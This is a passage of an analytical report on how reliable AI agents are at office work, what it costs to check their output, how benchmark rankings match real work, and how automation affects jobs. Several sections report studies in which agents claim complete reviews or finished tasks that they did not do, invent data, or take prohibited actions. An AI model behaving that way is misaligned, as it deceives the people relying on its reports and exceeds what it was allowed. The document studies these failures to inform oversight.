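The failures concentrate in certain tasks. If the agent always solved the same 68.2 per cent of workdays and never the rest, both figures would be 68.2 per cent. The observed results lie between that extreme and what we would expect if each run succeeded or failed independently. Of the 94 workdays with three graded runs, the agent solved 47 every time, 32 sometimes and 15 never.

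A firm could take advantage of this by giving the agent the 47 and keeping the other work for its staff, if it knew which was which. A track record helps. The published figures imply how often the agent would pass the same workday twice in a row:

pass^2 = (3 × 68.2 + 50.0 − 84.0) ÷ 3 = 57 per cent

The agent would pass a repeat of the same workday about 83 per cent of the time after one success (57 ÷ 68.2), but only about 36 per cent of the time after one failure.

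But a short track record can make an agent look better than it is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an agent that has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task and tries each one ten times. If a firm calls a task reliable after at least nine successes, 38 per cent of the tasks will qualify by luck alone. The agent's measured success rate on those tasks will be 93 per cent, although its true rate is still 80 per cent.

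A firm also cannot always fix a failure by running the agent again. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 of the workdays in some runs but not in others. In 16 of those 32, a failed run included an action the task prohibited, such as the unapproved offer to the advertiser, and a second attempt would not undo that action.

### Has reliability improved along with success rates?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability should be measured separately. The Princeton team borrowed four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent behaves the same way each time, still works when its instructions or tools change slightly, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it fails.

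The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. It ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways and made the agents' tools fail at random. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

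The finding is easy to misread because the team tried to measure reliability separately from success. It measured the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails a task therefore gets the same perfect score for it as one that always succeeds. If we apply the formula to *CoworkerBench*, GPT-5.5 scores 0.80 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.70, even though GPT-6.2 Astra solved 50 per cent of the workdays every time and GPT-5.5 solved only 10 per cent every time. The newer model is much more useful, but it also has more tasks on which a manager can't predict the result.

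### When does it pay to hand over a task?

Let *a* be the cost of one attempt by the agent, *c* the cost of checking the result, *h* the cost of having a person do the task, and *p* the agent's success rate. Suppose the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch. The firm always pays for the attempt and the check, and it pays for the person only when the agent fails:

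expected cost = *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Handing over the task pays if this is less than *h*, which means:

*p* > (*a* + *c*) ÷ *h*

With illustrative costs of $4 for the agent, $10 for the check and $50 for the person, the threshold is 14 ÷ 50, or 28 per cent. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would lower the average cost to $49, and one that succeeds 68 per cent of the time would lower it to $30.

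The formula assumes that the person always gets the task right, the checker never rejects good work, a failed attempt is useless but harmless, and all tasks cost the same.

Even if the agent were free, the threshold would fall only from 28 to 20 per cent. If the check cost $40, the threshold would rise to 88 per cent, and at $46 or more even a perfect agent would save nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, and treats verification as the main constraint on longer and more complex tasks.

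Some work takes almost as much effort to check as to do. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a draft, but nothing in the draft points to a precedent it omits. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, concludes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research.

The firm could also let the agent try again until it succeeds. This takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, so the cost is (*a* + *c*) ÷ *p* and the threshold stays the same. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and agents fail some tasks every time. For four models in the browser test by Artificial Analysis, between 29 and 54 per cent of the points lost were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

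### GDPval's estimate of the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation with measured times. In their scenario, an expert reviews the model's document and does the task alone if the document is worse than what the expert would have produced. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes for a review, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce a document. The threshold is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 404, which is also 28 per cent.

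The table shows how many times faster or cheaper the work becomes. Figures below 1 mean using the model makes the work slower or more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
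| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o is not reliable enough to save the expert time. Using it slows the expert down, and trying it repeatedly slows the expert down further. GPT-5 working alone is 90 times faster than the expert, but when the expert tries it once and reviews the result, it saves only about 11 per cent of the expert's time.

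Newer models save more time. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a business school professor repeats the calculation for GPT-5.2, which won or tied 72 per cent of its comparisons, and estimates that it would save three hours on a seven-hour task if the review takes an hour. But Lijo points out that if an expert still reviews everything, even a perfect model as fast as GPT-5 would make the work at most 3.6 times faster.

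The estimates for GPT-5 may be too low, because a document can be usable without being better than an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts reassess the documents that had lost to the human version. These experts rated only about 29 per cent of them as bad or catastrophic, and most often called them acceptable but weaker. If an expert had to redo only the bad and catastrophic ones, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times faster. The scenario also leaves out the reviewing and correcting of human work and doesn't allow for reviews getting quicker with practice.

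Other omissions make the estimates too high. The scenario assumes that the expert never accepts a bad document, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 3 per cent of the losing documents, or roughly 2 per cent of all documents, were catastrophic. With one try, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If the expert missed a fifth of the catastrophic documents, the firm would accept one in about every 270 tasks. The saving would disappear if each of these cost the firm more than about $15,000.

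### What if the checker misses mistakes?

Let *s* be the share of failures that slip through and *L* the loss from each one. The average cost of a failure is then (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *L*, and handing over the task pays if:

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *a* − *c*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *L*)

If a fifth of failures slip through and each costs $1,000, the average failure costs $240 instead of $50. The threshold rises from 28 to 85 per cent. The table uses the same illustrative costs throughout:

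| Arrangement | Failures that slip through | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check | None | 28% |
| Imperfect check | 20% | 85% |
| Poor check | 70% | 95.0% |
| No check | All | 95.4% |

A poor check is hardly better than none, because it still costs $10 and stops few of the expensive mistakes.

A slip-through rate of 20 per cent may be optimistic. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients, some with planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The medical site epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without edits. The exercise was simulated, and doctors might read more carefully when replying to real patients.

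Consultants also traded accuracy for speed in an experiment that Lijo reanalysed. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0 per cent were right. Lijo calculates that the time saved would be worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

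People may also skip checks because somebody else pays for the mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a mathematical model in which rational workers choose how much to delegate and check. Suppose an agent succeeds nine times in ten, and a missed mistake costs the firm $1,000 but gives the clerk only $100 worth of trouble. Checking catches a mistake in 8 per cent of tasks, and each catch spares the clerk that $100 of trouble but adds $50 of work. A check is therefore worth $4 to the clerk on average, but takes $10 worth of effort. The clerk skips it, and the firm loses money on an agent that would have been profitable with checks. In the model, a small difference in how well workers spot errors can determine whether they check.

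Misjudging the agent's success rate has the same effect. Lijo had Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 review 40 AI-written financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every mistake when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave 3 per cent instead, it checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and nine of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. This was one AI model following explicit instructions about costs, so we can't infer from it how people would behave. But a firm would give its reviewers the same kind of false information if it assumed that an agent would succeed as often on the firm's own work as on an easy benchmark.

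### Do agents notice and report their own mistakes?

A firm could spend less on checking if agents flagged work that might be wrong. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working through a command line tried to verify their solutions more than 99 per cent of the time. Many errors still survived, and the agents fixed only about half of those they detected.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model to inspect its solutions and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its solutions were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77 and 22 per cent.

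The models' estimates hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones. This is a larger problem than constant overconfidence, which a firm could correct by lowering every estimate. Given one good and one bad solution, the models rated the good one higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. Telling the models to look for bugs raised this to 64 per cent for Opus 4.5, although with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' average confidence is closer to their real success rate. The models' ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks. A firm therefore can't yet rely on an agent's confidence to decide which work to check.

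The agent's final report can also be misleading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. All the files fit within the models' working memory. In 67.9 per cent of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

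Some false reports are harder to spot because most of the work is real. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent changed some code, passed 225 tests and reported that the work was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place.

How often agents falsely report finishing a task varies widely between models and settings. On Microsoft's simulated workplace test, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini reported finishing without having acted in 27.5 per cent of the tasks it took on, while no other model exceeded 14.8 per cent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failed customer service conversations. Agents wrongly told the customer that the job was done in nearly half of the failures in airline and retail service, but in only 3 per cent of those in telecoms, where the simulated customer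 could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not be the only reason for the gap.

Using another AI system to check the work would be cheap, but it is effective only for some tasks. The five AI judges in Advani's study were poor at recognising false reports, partly because they relied on the agents' confident wording. Lijo's reviewer, by contrast, corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed the error. It could compare the figures with company filings, but a firm may have no such record for a negotiation or a piece of advice.

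### When could a firm stop checking?

Whether an agent saves money can depend on whether the firm checks its work. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a check misses a fifth of its failures, the average task with a check costs $14 + 0.1 × $240 = $38, using the illustrative costs from before. That is $12 less than a person. Without a check, the average task costs $4 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $104, more than twice as much as a person. Rabanser and colleagues likewise write that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. An agent that succeeds only 30 per cent of the time can still be worth using if checks are cheap and catch every failure.

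A firm can therefore be justified in using an agent with a modest score as an assistant, but even a high score may not justify leaving it unsupervised. The gap between the two requirements depends on the cost of checking. In this example, an unsupervised agent becomes cheaper than a person at a success rate of 95.4 per cent, but checking its work remains worthwhile until the rate reaches 98.7 per cent. If the check cost $1 instead of $10, it would be worthwhile up to 99.9 per cent.

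Benchmarks are too small to establish success rates this high. An agent that solved all 100 tasks on a test could still have a true failure rate of 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that the failure rate is below 1.3 per cent, the firm would need about 230 successes in a row on its own tasks, and someone would have to check each one.

Much office work has lower stakes. If a mistake costs only the $50 to redo the task, an unsupervised agent pays for itself at a success rate of 8 per cent. A firm could therefore let a mediocre agent sort newsletters unsupervised well before it trusted a much better agent to pay wages.

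## Do agents that rank higher on tests do better at real work?

A firm that lets an agent sort its newsletters may wonder whether to pay more for one that scores ten points higher on an office test. It only needs to know whether the higher score means better work, not what share of the work either agent could do. To answer this in general, researchers have to rank several models both on a test and on work that somebody needs done, then compare the two rankings. They have compared tests with other tests much more often than with such work.

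### Agreement between tests

Models that rank high on one test usually rank high on others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of tests from a set of 17. This correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs. For tests from different categories it was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for tests from the same category.

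Some of this agreement only reflects the models' ages. Newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, as Epoch AI points out, but that is little help to a firm choosing between models released this autumn.

Two tests can also agree and both be wrong about work, because they leave out the same things. The high correlation between general ability and success on *CoworkerBench* doesn't settle whether higher-ranked agents do better at real work, since that workplace is a simulation too. The rank correlation of 0.90 between the Remote Labor Index's automated judge and its human evaluators doesn't settle it either, because it compares two ways of grading the same projects. The human evaluators' verdicts are better evidence, and the Center for AI Safety found that the newest models do substantially better than their predecessors by that measure.

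### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried handing several of Ho's own tasks to AI. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. It looked fine at first, but the style and some of the facts were off, and Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho also asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, to move a finished article to two websites, but it moved only part of the text to one of them and had trouble with the footnotes. In forecasts published by Epoch AI, Ho gave AI a 5 per cent chance of managing the writing task by the end of 2026 and a 50 per cent chance by around the end of 2028.

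Epoch followed this with a larger test in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

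Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two models' work met 65 per cent of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. As with partial scores on TheAgentCompany, the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so meeting 65 per cent of the requirements does not mean doing 65 per cent of the work.

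One of the mistakes was serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A colleague who trusted the write-up would have been misled, and could have discovered the error only by checking the settings.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. Agents did worse on a separate test of original research, in which Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best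 attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and models do better under less strict ones. Fortune (2026) reports that in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, models from late 2025 produced usable answers on about 65 per cent of tasks, but their chance of producing work rated superior never exceeded 50 per cent. The two 65 per cent figures measure different things, because the best models Epoch tested completed none of their tasks.

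Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. With that task included, the best agent would probably have succeeded at one of twelve tasks instead of none of eleven. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. This is a small example of the pattern that believers in test scores expect, in which staff hand over a task once an agent is good enough at it. But Epoch studies AI for a living, and other employers may be slower to notice when an agent has become good enough.

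The models' ranking on Epoch's tasks broadly matches their ranking on tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally trail the leading closed models on tests. They also did worse on Epoch's tasks, struggling even with the clearly defined ones. The match is looser among the leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they did about equally well on Epoch's tasks. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, chance could easily hide or create a small difference.

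A top rank on the index did not mean that a model met the standard for employees either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, set a record of 174 on the index. When Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, the two that led the index still fell short.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software offers a closer comparison, because researchers can grade the same piece of work twice. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, who decides which changes to merge.

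METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only about 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that the maintainers approved a model's patches as often as the human ones.

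The models passed the tests on about 56 per cent of the 95 problems. Before this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged a patch for only about 21 per cent, a gap of 35 percentage points. After it, the gap was still 24 points on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

METR gives the average gap for all five models and for the four Claude models alone, and we can work out GPT-5's from the difference:

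| | Passed the automated tests | Merged, relative to human patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four Claude models | 54% | 33% | 21 points |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 26% | 39 points |
| Average of all five | 56% | 32% | 24 points |

GPT-5 scored ten points above the Claude average on the tests but about seven points below it when maintainers reviewed the code. It fell behind mainly because its code was substantially worse in quality, for example in style or in following a project's standards, which automated tests don't check. Because the maintainers reviewed so few patches, GPT-5 may be no worse than the average Claude model, but it no longer had the lead it had on the tests.

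Among the Claude models, the maintainers' ranking matched the test ranking more closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 problems, 3.7 Sonnet on 51, Opus 4 on 60 and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and the maintainers also preferred each model to the one before. The sizes of the gains differed, though. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers merged hardly any more of its patches, because many of the new solutions were poorly written. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more than Opus 4, and its main advance was in code quality.

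Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this result is shaky. Without GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, and in one of the three projects the merge rate improved faster than the test score.

As OpenAI points out, automated tests can also wrongly reject a solution, because developers write them to check one particular change and a different one may work equally well. METR looked for such cases among 27 problems on which a model had failed the tests and found a good patch for only one. A sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 18 per cent, but the error in the models' favour was clearly larger.

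The comparison with people is less fair because a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises the patch, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality, and doesn't regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests that they would normally require from a contributor, which favoured the models. The reviews were hypothetical, and the newest model dates from 2025.

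### Developers with and without AI

A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save a developer time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) directly measured how AI affects the time developers take. They asked 16 developers to choose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, although the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

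A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in an update:

| Developers | Start | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them in the second trial | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
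| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The change is in the direction we would expect from rising test scores, but both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. The data probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Some developers declined to take part, partly because they wanted to keep using AI and partly, it seems, because the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.

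A reanalysis of the data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 per cent over all tasks and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI helps, the tasks they held back probably had larger savings.

METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent worked, so the time spent on a task was hard to record. The trials also can't isolate the effect of the models, because between the two trials developers started using tools that let an agent work through a whole task, and they had more practice. To isolate that effect, an experiment would have to give different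 people different models at the same time.

### Giving people stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran such an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, or $30 if it received a grade of 5 or higher.

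Access to any of the models helped a lot. Base pay per minute, which mainly reflects speed, rose from $0.69 to $1.24, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

The evidence that better models helped more is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Merali calculates that people finished 8 per cent faster for each year of model progress, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. But the calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the 8 per cent may come from having AI at all rather than a newer model. Merali also compared the models by the amount of computation used to train them. Ten times as much computation was associated with about 6 per cent less time, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about three out of ten such experiments.

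The quality of the work barely depended on the model. Merali examined this on the analytical tasks, which don't require outside tools, and had the graders score the models' own answers as well:

| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | About 4.3 |
| No AI | — | 3.5 |

People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. This cost them money, because they would have earned the bonus by submitting a model's answer unchanged if its grade was above 5. Merali concludes that people bring the work closer to their own level. They may also have explained the task to the model less fully than the researchers did, and so never seen its better answers.

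The result means that a ranking's value to a firm depends on how the firm uses the model. Most benchmarks grade a model working alone. In this experiment, such a test would have correctly predicted which model's answers were best for a firm that uses them unedited, but it would not have predicted the quality of the work at a firm where staff write the final version. Having staff write the final version still seems to be the more common practice, since people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

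An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result for strong models. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a paper with the same main title, assigned 13 models to 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks. When the model had ten times as much training computation, they worked 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. The overall result may have been more favourable because a translator can paste in the whole text, which gives the model most of what it needs.

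Neither experiment is strong evidence about agents. In the later one, participants had only a chatbot, which could not carry out steps in other software for them. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several of those steps, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Merali also ordered the models by release date and computation rather than test score. These are imperfect substitutes for test scores, since release date accounted for only about half of the differences in general ability that Zhu measured.

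### How agents and people do the same work

A score also doesn't show how an agent reached its result, which matters to whoever has to check it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, designing a logo and predicting stock prices. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software, including AI. The four agents worked in TheAgentCompany's simulated office.

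The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even for design, which people do by eye. They finished at least 88 per cent faster than people and cost at least 90 per cent less. But their work was worse, and sometimes they hid the reason. Some invented data to deliver a plausible result. Others could not read a file the user had supplied, so they used a different one they found online. Such behaviour can also distort a ranking, because a careless grader will place an agent that makes up a number above one that stops and reports a problem.

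About a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools. Workers who fitted AI into their usual workflow were 24.3 per cent more efficient, while those who let it do the work were slowed by 17.7 per cent, largely because they had to check and debug the output. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so other differences between them or their tasks may explain part of this gap. The gap is still much larger than the 8 per cent a year that Merali attributes to better models, so a firm may gain more by changing how its staff use an agent than by buying a higher-ranked one.

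The agents in this comparison are old (one ran on GPT-4o), and newer models may need less checking. The study is also only partly independent of benchmarks, since its office environment and some of its tasks came from one.

### How far can a firm trust the order?

Few studies rank several models both by a test and by the judgement of people who do the work, and those that do are small. METR compared five models and Epoch six. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

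The available evidence suggests that tests rank models correctly more often than they predict the models' success rates at real work. SWE-bench Verified overstated the merge rate by 24 points, even after the correction for strict reviewers, but correctly ranked each Claude model above the last. It was wrong about a model from another developer that had a different weakness. Large differences, such as that between a current model and one from two years ago, are likely to carry over to real work, but a lead of a few points over a competitor's model may not.

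An overall rank can also hide how well an agent does in the field a firm cares about. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' test of specialist work, in November 2026, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. They also noticed people on social media criticising Astra and praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came sixth with about half of Astra's score. They think these opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, and that few of these users have problems hard enough to show what Astra can do. They built the test, so they have a stake in its ranking. They agree, though, that OpenAI's latest models are extremely unpleasant to work with. An office whose staff correct an agent's drafts all day could reasonably choose Neon.

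Trials inside a single workplace don't usually show whether agents that rank higher on tests do better work, because they involve one model at a time. A reporter at the technology newsletter Platformer built an agent that took assignments from the editor and wrote the section that the reporter normally writes. In Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, the reporter recalls that this went pretty well, although the reporter kept the job. About six months later, the reporter had Fable 5 try the editor's job. The second trial used a newer model on a different job, so the two trials can't show whether the newer model is the better journalist. News that a company has replaced some of its staff with an agent has the same limitation.

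A firm could compare two agents on its own work, but it would need many tasks to do so. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60 per cent of the firm's tasks and the other on 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the firm would have to grade about 350 tasks for each agent, or somewhat fewer if both do the same ones. An office that processes hundreds of invoices a week could do this in a few days, but one that writes a dozen research reports a year would have to rely on published tests or its staff's opinion.

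## Why might an agent do the tasks and the job remain?

A firm with an agent good enough to process its invoices still has to decide what to do with the clerk who used to process them. It could dismiss the clerk, assign them other work, or keep them on because it has won enough new customers to need them as much as before. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI agents existed, and developed models that explain how a job can survive after a machine takes over most of its tasks, and when it disappears.

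### The task model

Most research on automation treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this model to explain how computers had changed work in the US. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as in much of the work of bookkeepers and telephone operators. Tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as making a persuasive argument, were nonroutine. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones. For example, a lawyer with a better search tool would do better research.

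Data for 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction. From the 1970s, people's work shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks, mainly in industries that computerized quickly. These shifts raised the demand for college graduates, and almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks done within occupations that kept the same name.

Language models can now do some of the tasks that Autor and colleagues classed as nonroutine, such as writing arguments and reading scrawled handwriting. But the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks doesn't depend on which tasks AI can do.

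Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the model to separate the effects of technology that reduce employment from those that increase it. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the product and for the people who do the remaining tasks. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. For example, if an agent takes over a payroll clerk's calculations, somebody may have to configure the agent and investigate its mistakes.

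New tasks don't always make up for the lost ones. US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, and they attribute this to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### How much more will customers buy?

Suppose an agent takes over 60 per cent of the hours in a job at negligible cost. Work that took ten hours now takes four, so each worker can produce 2.5 times as much. The firm needs fewer workers only if it can't sell 2.5 times as much.

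How much more it sells depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If labour is the only cost and prices fall in step with it, the new price is 1 ÷ 2.5 of the old one. With a constant elasticity, customers then buy 2.5^*e* times as much. Since each worker produces 2.5 times as much, employment changes by the factor:

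2.5^*e* ÷ 2.5 = 2.5^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | Falls 37% |
| 1 | 2.5 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 4 times as high | Rises 58% |

The agent is the same in every row. With a more capable agent, employment would depend even more on demand. If the agent took over 90 per cent of the hours, employment would fall by 68 per cent at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 1.5.

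The effect on employment depends heavily on how far the price falls. If labour makes up only half of the firm's costs, or the firm keeps half of the savings as profit, the price falls by 30 per cent instead of 60. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 32 per cent instead of rising by 58. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 for employment to hold steady. Time spent checking the agent's work would reduce the gain in output per worker, which would make any rise or fall in employment smaller.

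People who expect demand to be elastic often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) argues that AI will likewise expand legal work by making it cheaper. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has applied the argument to white-collar work more widely.

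Fortune (2026) questions whether customers want many more legal memos, financial models and consulting decks than they already get. It also points out that cash machines didn't increase bank teller employment in the long run, and that accounting software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

The history of manufacturing gives some support to both sides. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, examined two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Employment grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. Later, when customers had most of what they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced employment.

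Demand for payroll work is probably inelastic, since a firm doesn't issue more payslips when they become cheaper. Demand for legal advice may be more elastic, because many people now go without it. An agent with the same success rate in both fields could reduce the number of payroll clerks and increase the number of lawyers.

### One weak step

The remaining 40 per cent of the work can determine how much the rest is worth, but the calculation above counts it only as a smaller quantity of labour. The economist Michael Kremer described this effect in 1993 with the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the value of a product is the quality of all its steps multiplied together. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth is half as good as it should be, the product loses half its value, and no improvement to the other nine can restore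 it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on each of the rest and do them better.

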